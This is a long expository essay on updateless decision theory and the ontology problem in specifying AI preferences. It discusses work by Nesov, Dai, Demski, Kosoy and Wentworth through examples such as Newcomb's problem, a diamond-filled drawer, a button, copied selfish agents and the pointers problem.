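In a follow-up in October 2010, Nesov dropped the requirement that the controlled object be a program. The agent now reasons in a formal theory, such as set theory or the standard axioms for whole numbers. In this theory, the symbol A stands for the action the agent will actually take, and U stands for the resulting utility. One set of axioms defines A by describing the agent. Another set defines U, and Nesov calls this set the agent's preference. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

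The possible actions have to be expressions that the agent can recognize and carry out. "1" can be one of them but "A" can't, even though they stand for the same action, because an agent can't follow the instruction to do whatever it is going to do.

Possible worlds are the outcomes that appear in the statements the agent proves. Each action has at most one, so an agent with two actions considers at most two possible worlds. If the agent runs out of time before proving anything about an action, that action has no possible world and is left out of the comparison. Which worlds count as possible therefore depends partly on how good the agent is at finding proofs.

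Newcomb's problem takes only a few axioms to state in this form. Let U = L + S, where L is 1,000,000 if A = 1 and 0 otherwise, and S is 1,000 if A = 2 and 0 otherwise. The table compares this definition with one that states the same number directly.

| Axioms for U | Proved value of U if A = 1 | Proved value of U if A = 2 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = L + S | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| U = 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Either |

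Under both definitions U is 1,000,000, but only the first gives the agent a reason to return 1. A reader had suggested that a preference should be the function a program computes, since many programs compute the same function. Nesov answered that a world program without arguments computes a single constant, and that how the program defines this constant matters, rather than its value.

Dai's agent receives its utility function as an input, whereas Nesov's agent derives one, a rule that gives 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. There can be only one such rule for the available actions, because if two rules gave different values for an action, the agent could derive a contradiction from taking it. Once the agent has the rule, it can discard the axioms for U.

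### Why Nesov left programs behind

Nesov had earlier assumed, as he thought Dai did, that any preference could be expressed as a preference about programs. The agent is a program, and it can directly control only its own behavior. But someone may value a thing whose definition doesn't mention programs, and Nesov saw no easy way to convert a preference for that thing into one about programs. Extracting the necessary information from the definition might be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could do it in every case. He therefore wanted the agent to work on the conversion while making decisions, rather than have the designer finish it beforehand.

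For example, suppose U is 1 if a pattern in the Game of Life keeps changing forever and 0 if it eventually stops. Action 1 builds a glider gun on an empty grid, and action 2 builds a square of four live cells. A program that calculated U by running the game would never finish for the glider gun, and no program can calculate U for every starting pattern. But the agent can prove that this gun produces gliders forever and that this square never changes, so it chooses the gun. Dai's utility function could express the same goal, but only if the designer listed a program that runs the game.

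A critic in a 2010 discussion with Nesov doubted that "control" was the right word for such cases. Whether the number of your open eyes is odd or even depends on you, but the critic wouldn't have said that you control this abstract quantity unless it had a physical effect, such as lighting a lamp when it was odd. Nesov replied that control is whatever presents the consequences of a decision to the agent's preference. He argued that a theory of control has to cover abstractions if people can value them, and that it can treat the physical world as one more mathematical structure.

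The critic's larger worry was that preferences about abstractions, especially infinite ones, would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. One such problem is that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Suppose action 1 gives a utility of 10 if this is true and 0 if it is false, while action 2 gives 5. An agent that uses only the usual axioms can prove a utility only for action 2, so it takes action 2. If its designer adds the continuum hypothesis as an axiom, it takes action 1, but few people who want diamonds have an opinion about which axiom to add.

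Nesov agreed that this was scary. He had hoped to avoid it by limiting preference to programs, but his investigation led him back to the harder problem. Going back to programs would remove only some of the trouble, because the usual axioms also don't determine whether certain programs ever stop.

The critic also pointed out that human decision-making evolved in one clear reality, and saw no reason to expect a unique way of extending human goals to all mathematical structures. Tiny differences in framing might lead people to many decision theories with different recommendations. Nesov's formalism doesn't rule this out, because it allows any consistent set of axioms for U.

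Someone still has to write those axioms. For counterfactual mugging, the axioms would have to specify both runs, the weight of each, and that the balance is what the agent values, so the designer would still supply membership, weighting and evaluation. For diamonds, the axioms would have to define a diamond and state which structures to search for them. The agent can't fill in anything the axioms omit by observing, because Nesov's agent, like Dai's, learns nothing new about its preference from what it sees.

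### Utility without complete worlds

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description, such as the position and momentum of every particle, and a computable function assigns each world a utility. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function has to be able to detect them from the description of the particles. Demski said he hadn't seen anyone defend the whole view in print, but thought many people made at least some of its assumptions.

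His alternative uses axioms that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The agent has a collection of events, which are propositions it can think about, and can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Each event has a probability P and a utility U. Events about quarks are no more basic than events about tables, since the agent infers both quarks and tables from what it senses. The axioms assume that the agent can always add more detail to an event, so no event describes a complete world.

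The utilities of different events have to fit together. For any events E and A,

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose a robot might leave a drawer shut, and the drawer might contain a diamond. "Shut with a diamond" has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 10, while "shut and empty" has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 2. The robot can calculate the expected utility of leaving the drawer shut from these four numbers, without describing any atoms: (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 8.

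The framework can be combined with updateless choice. The formula divides by P(E), so an event with zero probability has no utility, and an agent that has updated on heads can't assign a value to what Omega pays after tails. But an agent that keeps its original probabilities can compare the events "my policy is to pay" and "my policy is to refuse", and choose to pay. The agent's own choices can be events because, as *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't separate acts from states of the world. One commenter on Demski's post suspected that this builds in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Demski thought the suspicion was fair, although the paper treats the framework as compatible with different decision rules.

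### The button

Demski's main example is a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1, but if there isn't one, the search never ends, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. This utility function therefore isn't computable, so reductive utility excludes it. Kosoy's 2015 condition on utilities excluded a similar button.

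An agent that assigns utilities to events needs only a probability that it will ever press. In Demski's example, the agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, leaving 1/2 for never pressing. If it keeps waiting, its expectations are as follows.

| Days without a press | Probability that it ever presses | Expected utility |
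|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses immediately. It never has to evaluate an infinite string.

One reader objected that Demski had chosen a bad description of the world, since everything is easy to compute with just two possible worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski replied that the agent sees only whether it has pressed the button on a given day, and two worlds are too few to represent what it sees. In reply to someone else, he had considered adding an extra digit to the front of the string, set to 1 if the agent ever presses the button. But then a 1 followed only by zeros describes a world where the agent both presses the button at some point and never presses it, and no one can detect the contradiction by examining a finite part of the string. He later conceded that he had shown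 in his post only that one particular view has a plausibly more useful alternative, and had not made a case against utility functions.

Kosoy wasn't convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and found discontinuous ones, like the one in the button example, strange and poorly motivated. An agent with a discontinuous utility may have no best policy. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, so pressing on the first day is worth 9 and on the tenth 9.9, while never pressing is still worth −10. Whichever day the agent picks, pressing a day later is worth more.

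She also showed that the calculation in the table depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. A machine could instead pick a random computer program at the start and press the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process for as many days as they like, but the probability that the machine ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The expected utility is therefore uncomputable too.

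Demski prefers a looser framework based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which traders profit from inconsistent prices and so gradually remove the inconsistencies. He would treat expected utilities in the same way, with no utility function behind them. He acknowledged that if waiting brings some benefit, such an agent might forever put off pressing the button while always believing that it would eventually press it. He aimed to avoid ruling out any coherent preference that people might have. He hoped for a limit on how much the agent loses through its mistakes, instead of a guarantee that it finds the best policy, and wanted people to judge when it had waited too long.

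The example shows that an agent can sometimes act sensibly on a utility it couldn't compute from complete worlds. It doesn't help much with ontology, because everyone agrees on what a press is and the agent can see whether one has happened.

### Coarse concepts and fine physics

Kosoy agreed with Demski that a utility function shouldn't require the agent to know microscopic physics in advance, but she thought it could still be defined over worlds. The designer describes these worlds in whatever coarse terms suit the goal, such as people or drawers. The agent then learns a detailed model of how things in those terms behave, and this model can contain atoms or fields. If the goal is to fill a drawer, physics helps the agent predict whether the drawer will be full, but the utility depends only on whether it is. For people, the utility function would include a model of a person with many adjustable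 parameters, and anything that fit the model would count as a person.

Demski asked whether such an agent would be afraid of every unusual experiment, since its coarse model couldn't rule out that strange conditions destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent's prior covers many detailed versions of the coarse model, so the agent isn't equally uncertain about all microscopic possibilities. Demski accepted this.

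He was less convinced that people have any fixed set of coarse terms. Someone might value beautiful things whether or not anybody sees them, and it is unclear which objects that value applies to. He also imagined reconciling the views of a classical economist, for whom only individuals have utility, with those of a hippie who thinks in terms of good and bad energy. Averaging their views wouldn't work, because they mostly talk about different things. Combining them would take philosophical work that might never be finished, so he didn't want to assume that the result would be a function of any particular set of objects.

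Kosoy found observer-independent beauty too poorly defined to discuss and asked for a simple example, like a diamond maximizer. She saw no reason a mathematical theory of rational agents should reconcile economists with hippies. People are only partly coherent, and she would model their preferences as changing over time in ways an AI has to learn.

In a later review of Demski's post, she said the problem of ontology was real but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms only hinted at a solution. In her view, a complete solution would have to specify the language of the events and how observations change their utilities. She added that infra-Bayesian physicalism already handles ontology with a utility function, although it has drawbacks such as the monotonicity principle.

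Her criticism of the axioms seems right to me, but her own suggestion is also largely incomplete, because the detailed model has to specify which arrangements of atoms make a drawer full. If the agent can look inside, it can learn this from experience. If the drawer is sealed, as in the case where de Blanc's method failed, observation can't distinguish the correct connection from the reverse, so the designer would have to build the correct one into the coarse model.

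### What keeps an event the same event?

Demski's agent can add new events as it learns, but the axioms don't determine their utilities. Suppose the robot discovers carbon-14 and splits "shut with a diamond" into a diamond of pure carbon-12 (probability 0.2) and a diamond with some carbon-14 in it (probability 0.1). The two utilities, weighted by probability, must average to the old value of 10. They could both be 10, or the first could be 15 and the second 0. The formula permits either, so the agent can be coherent and still have no answer to whether a diamond with carbon-14 in it counts as a diamond.

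Philosophers call the corresponding problem for beliefs "awareness growth". Ordinary updating can't handle it, because an agent that is certain one of two possibilities is true has no probability left for a third. Under a proposed rule, Reverse Bayesianism, the agent gives the new possibility some probability and keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If the robot gives "diamond" 0.6 and "empty" 0.4, then thinks of a third possibility and gives it 0.2, the first two shrink to 0.48 and 0.32.

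In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) raises a problem for this rule and argues that no plausible restriction on it gives the right results. *Awareness revision and belief extension* concludes from this that the agent must first work out which new propositions are the same as which old ones, and that only then can a rule extend the agent's beliefs.

The carbon-14 case shows how much the first step matters. Suppose the robot considers a diamond with carbon-14 half as likely as a pure one. If the old "diamond" covered both kinds, the probability that the drawer is empty stays at 0.4. If it meant only pure carbon-12, keeping the ratio of 3 to 2 between "diamond" and "empty" lowers that probability to about 0.31. Both calculations follow the same rule for ratios, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

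A designer who uses Demski's approach faces the first step even before the agent learns anything new, because the events are expressed in the agent's concepts and the designer has to find the one that means "there is a diamond in the drawer" before giving it a high utility. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy using the utilities it starts with, and at that point it may have no event for carbon-14. The designer could have the agent defer to the values it would adopt after discovering carbon-14, but what it did about carbon-14 would then depend on its rule for adopting them.

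## Reading the list from human values

Diamonds and gliders are practice goals, but Dai wanted an AI whose preferences match a person's. That would require a way to map "fuzzy human preferences" onto mathematical structures. A designer who had such a mapping would derive the list of programs from human preferences instead of inventing it.

### A preference that nobody can type in

Nesov described the main obstacle in a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An engineer can have a computer do calculations too tedious for a person, because the engineer can state both the problem (a building plan) and the rules for solving it (the laws of mechanics). People can't state their preferences this way because the complete statement is too big. Human minds hold these preferences but can't work out most of what follows from them, and programmers can't enter them into the machines that could. Nesov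 concluded that a single system needs both the preferences and the computing power, and that ordinary programming can't combine them.

In the same discussion, Dai considered an AI that does what its creator would want. He imagined two people who each build an AI to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Dai expected the people to want their AIs to defect, even if that meant adding an exception to the code. An AI without exceptions could imagine that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every possible input. It would then return the entry for the input it received. In counterfactual mugging it would pay, because a creator who wrote the table before the coin toss would want it to.

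Such a table would replace the list of programs, since its entries would already reflect the creator's beliefs and values. But the AI would have to work out the entries from a model of its creator, and Nesov's dilemma applies to that model too.

One reader asked what happens if Omega makes its prediction before the creator starts coding. A creator who considers only the physical effects of a choice will reason that no table can change a prediction already made, and will write "refuse". Dai agreed that the AI would then refuse. The reader also argued that if another agent built the creator, the AI should perhaps defer to that agent's beliefs instead. Each version of the AI creates the next one, so calling one stage "the creator" seems arbitrary. For a human creator, the same argument leads back to evolution, and few people want an AI to do whatever spreads their genes.

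Another objection was that human creators have brains rather than decision theories. Dai suggested approximating a person by choosing from a set of possible decision theories, priors and utility functions, though he wasn't recommending the design. It is hard to make that choice from a person's behavior. Someone who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 may want money and reason badly, or may reason well and have an odd preference for $1,000 in that one situation. A contributor to the thread described some badly designed AIs in the second way. Another replied that if you assume people are sane reasoners with crazy preferences, you will infer crazy preferences.

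### The robot that collected spare change

Dai later argued that people may lack something else a designer needs. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) begins with a robot that looks for spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects that obey high-school physics, and its utility function refers to those objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function can't use the new model as input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

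People also have values that refer to a simple model, which Dai divides into self, other people and "dumb matter". When they learn physics, they keep basing their values on this model and add rules that use physics formulas in certain cases, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles are a person. Dai thought this was clever but doubted it would still work once people had countless copies or merged into group minds. One reader imagined someone who wants everybody's views to count equally. Those values don't determine how many votes a voter should have after making a thousand copies of themselves.

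People can put off such questions until they arise, but whoever writes a UDT agent's utility function has to answer them in advance.

LessWrong's wiki entry on ontological crises gives loss of faith in God as a human example. Dai didn't consider it a severe crisis, since a world without gods is a special case in which the number of gods is zero, and people and matter stay the same. A reader pointed out that someone might rank God's displeasure above everything else, so that without God, their choices would depend entirely on considerations they had always ignored. Dai doubted that anyone really has such a ranking, and said that a person who did would keep acting as if God existed, because no evidence could reduce the probability to zero. UDT gives the same result, since programs that contain gods stay on the list.

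### Pain without a label

In the everyday model, each person has something like a label showing how much pain they feel. The history of a program that computes particles contains no such labels. For the list to express a wish for less pain, the designer has to write a function that takes any execution history and returns the amount of pain in it. This requires deciding when a fetus begins to feel pain, which animals feel it, and how accurate a simulation of a person must be to count as feeling it. One reader asked how much rounding error would turn a simulated person into random noise.

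Another reader saw no crisis here, saying that pain starts to matter at some point between a blob of cells and a newborn baby, that its importance increases gradually, and that people manage without a precise rule. A third reader asked at what stage of pregnancy the suffering of 100 fetuses would equal that of one newborn. Most people never need to answer this, but a utility function that adds up pain implies an answer even if no one has thought about it.

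A function that could read only labels would fail the same way as a diamond counter that recognizes only classical atoms. The agent would act for the sake of worlds where people really carry labels.

### Which copy is "me"?

Selfishness looks easier to express when a program runs only one copy of a person, because the person only has to treat the object labeled SELF differently from the others. A program that runs several copies has no single object for the label. Dai examined this problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), which describes three ways to build a selfish agent.

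| Design | What the agent cares about | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Utility depends on perceptions, as in AIXI | What it will perceive | It refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so it would want to redesign itself |
| Utility is a fixed function of the world, as in UDT | Whoever fits a detailed description of the agent, which the designer includes at the start | People aren't born with such a description in their brains |
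| Utility changes with each observation | Everyone at first, then only those who have made the same observations | The same as for the first design |

A reader replied that an agent needs no description, because it can point at itself. A number in a computer's memory can refer to a place in that computer's files, even if someone moves the computer, but on a different computer the same number refers to different data. Such a pointer might explain how a newborn can be selfish, but it doesn't help UDT. If a program runs two copies of an agent, the same pointer refers to a different individual in each copy, while the utility function depends only on the history of the whole program.

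Dai gave an example in which a selfish agent would want to redesign itself. The agent is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to choose the 2 units for the other copy. Afterwards, if the chooser is still selfish, it takes the 1 unit.

We can add a third option, 3 units for a stranger, to see how Dai's third design behaves. The table shows the value of each option to the agent at three points in time.

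| Time | Whom the agent cares about | 1 unit for the chooser | 2 units for the other copy | 3 units for a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first observation | Everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Just before the copying | Both future copies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After the chooser learns that it has the choice | The chooser | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best option differs each time. UDT needs one fixed utility function, so its designer has to pick a row. Dai expected an AI of the third design to freeze whatever values it had when it redesigned itself. A person might instead decide that the changes in their values were a mistake and undo them. Someone who went back to the first row would no longer be selfish. People could also keep their inconsistent way of making decisions because they value having a decision process that isn't too alien. Dai didn't know which of these was right.

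UDT allows an agent to favor one copy, but both copies must then favor the same one. Suppose that the copies wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and each can take 1 unit for itself or give 2 units to the other. Let w₁ and w₂ be the values that the utility function places on a unit for the copies in rooms 1 and 2. The copy in room 1 keeps its unit only if w₁ > 2w₂, and the copy in room 2 only if w₂ > 2w₁. Together these conditions imply w₁ > 4w₁, so the copies can't both keep their units unless w₁ is negative. Two selfish people would both keep their units, and each would end up with 1 unit instead of the 2 they would get if both gave.

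Dai took up the subject again in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), writing that UDT avoids the problem only because the form of its utility function rules out indexical values, which refer to "me", "here" or "now". People seem to have such values. Kosoy answered that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so not caring about them is a failure of rationality. She compared this failure to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The person's present and future selves then disagree, and Kosoy thought that rational agents could settle such disagreements by negotiating with themselves.

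The two rooms support Kosoy's view, since both copies gain from the commitment. Her argument is weaker for someone who already knows that they are the chooser and never made any commitment. Dai was not persuaded that the problem was close to a solution. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that use several versions of UDT. A designer could use such results to determine whether an agent would keep its values, but not to choose which row of the table to start from.

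The human idea of a self may also not fit an AI that runs as many instances at once. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* that AIs don't need to think of themselves as single instances, but might come to do so because people shape them to think like humans.

### An innate model of people

Kosoy's 2015 method would let a designer use the everyday model without first translating it into physics. According to *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, human preferences concern concepts from an "innate" model, which people are born with or acquire in early childhood. This model describes the world mostly in terms of people, their emotions and their interactions, perhaps with some parts of wild nature. The designer could define utility on it and have the agent look for people in every program, as the glider maximizer looks for the Game of Life. The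 agent would care about anything that a short program can decode into an innate concept. Kosoy expected this to include living people and whole-brain emulations, which are detailed simulations of particular brains.

The innate model would then determine what is valuable in each program. But someone has to write that model down, and false readings would be even harder to rule out than with diamonds, because by Dai's description the human model is a hodgepodge of heuristics.

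The SELF label causes a further problem, because one decoding can attach it to you and another to your neighbor or your copy. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter decodings, so a selfish agent built this way would presumably favor whoever was easiest to locate.

Kosoy's method requires utility to have an upper limit, and a reader also doubted that human utility has one if people could live forever. Kosoy replied that a bounded function can still include a finite bonus for eternal life. In her example, T years of life are worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and an endless life is worth 2. If τ is 100 years, a century is worth about 0.63 and a thousand years about 0.99995. Her method excludes utilities that suddenly drop in the limit, but it allows this sudden rise. With these values, a coin toss between living forever and dying at once is worth 1, which is more than any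 finite life. Anyone who would refuse that bet needs a different function. The reader liked the idea, calling it "sneaky", but still had doubts.

A formal definition could lose part of human reasoning. Kosoy's only suggestion for avoiding this was to join the messy foundations of human thought directly to a more powerful engine of cognition, and she wasn't sure the idea made sense. Joining them would combine Nesov's two components without anyone having to state the preference.

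### Ghosts and trees

An innate model may also contain things that don't exist. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) examines this difficulty using an idealized person who reasons perfectly from a model of the world and maximizes expected utility. The person observes some variables, such as the light reaching their eyes, but has to infer most of the others. These latent variables include trees, cars and other people's happiness.

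Human values mostly depend on the true state of latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them. If your friend went missing ten years ago, you may hope they are living happily, even though you will never find out. But a latent variable belongs to a model and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, corresponds to a person's latent variables in the world or in another model, and to define "corresponds."

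Asking people doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if they notice mass graves in a news photograph, but can't react to a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI might conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions wouldn't fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's. The AI can't learn everything from behavior either, because a person's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect.

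Wentworth concludes that the AI has a problem whichever model it uses. The person's model may predict badly, and a better one may leave the variables that matter to the person undefined. A UDT agent faces the second problem.

Ghosts may be one of the easier cases for UDT. If every program is on the list, some programs contain ghosts, and the agent can keep caring about them after it learns that its own world has none. In a world without ghosts, the total happiness of ghosts is zero, much as Dai's godless world has zero gods. Cases where other values depend on the missing thing are harder. If someone keeps promises only because their ancestors' ghosts are watching, the function has to determine whether promises matter in a world without ghosts.

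Wentworth thinks that some latent variables do correspond to something real. Trees share a pattern, so even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others. His later theorem with Lorell on natural latents makes part of this idea precise. The same reasoning might help an AI identify people as a kind of thing. It wouldn't identify "me", because examining one copy of a person reveals what all the copies have in common, but not which of them is "me".

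In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski noted that readers had taken several related problems to be the central one. Finding trees in another model and deciding what to do about ghosts are different problems, and solving the first might not help with the second.

### Is there a correct translation?

Despite his doubts, Dai hoped at the end of his 2012 post that a single algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other might solve many ethical problems at once, if selfishness, pain and similar problems are all ontological crises. De Blanc's map is an algorithm of this kind for small models. One of Dai's readers was more confident, arguing that everything real reduces to physical and logical facts, so if everything a person values is real, there must be some way to state those values in fundamental terms.

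Dai asked whether anyone had completed such a reduction even for apples. It would have to settle whether an apple carved from marble counts, or one in virtual reality. The answer usually doesn't matter for apples, but the same kind of question about pain would affect what the agent does. The reader compared moral reasoning to mathematics, where people can argue about something definite even when a conjecture is unproved. Dai replied that mathematicians seem to approximate an ideal form of reasoning that doesn't depend on the order in which they hear arguments, and that usually only one such ideal is close to what they do. He wasn't sure that either was true of morality. The reader pointed to moral progress and to the moral questions on which people agree. But people who agree about ordinary cases can still be approximating different ideals, which might conflict once there are copies and simulations.

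Another reader thought a translation already exists, because the world determines a person's mental picture of it and the picture determines a value judgment. Dai asked what the mapping from world to picture was, since it would have to work for any possible state of the world. The reader answered that people can describe it as they learn how their brains depend on physics. This is reasonable for a world that contains the person's brain, but most programs on a UDT agent's list contain no such brain. Even where one exists, the judgment depends on what the person sees, so an undetected genocide wouldn't affect it.

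Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that the usual examples of these crises have fairly obvious resolutions, and describes one that its author wouldn't know how to resolve. If there is no single correct answer, part of the translation is a choice. A reader of Dai's post argued that the problem has too many solutions, because many different goals would lead the robot to collect change in an ordinary house. On this view, the problem would be unsolvable only if people insisted that their new values be the only possible translation of the old ones.

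Dai worried that people might insist on something close to this. Many dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation. Values that evolution put together haphazardly may not have a principled translation. He thought LessWrong's members gave too little consideration to nihilism, the possibility that there is no solution.

One reply to Wentworth was that nobody should impose a translation from outside, because the right one depends on the person's own preferences. As with carbon-14, more facts might not settle the matter. For example, a reader of Dai's 2011 post asked whether people really have selfish values or just falsely assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Correcting a false belief would make the agent less selfish, whereas a faithful translation would preserve a selfish value. The reader thought deciding which description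 fits people is partly a moral judgment.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025), a list of problems he had tried to explain to others, still included decision theory and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. He wrote there that he felt some hopelessness about getting the relevant people to understand all of the problems. One source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand them, but that would require AI that is good at philosophy. A commenter wasn't sure anyone could improve an AI's philosophical ability faster than its other abilities, because philosophy depends on general skills such as reasoning precisely and noticing confusion. A capable adviser could still help by working out what each translation would lead to. If the choice between translations is partly a matter of preference, people would have to make it themselves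 or let the adviser's preferences decide.
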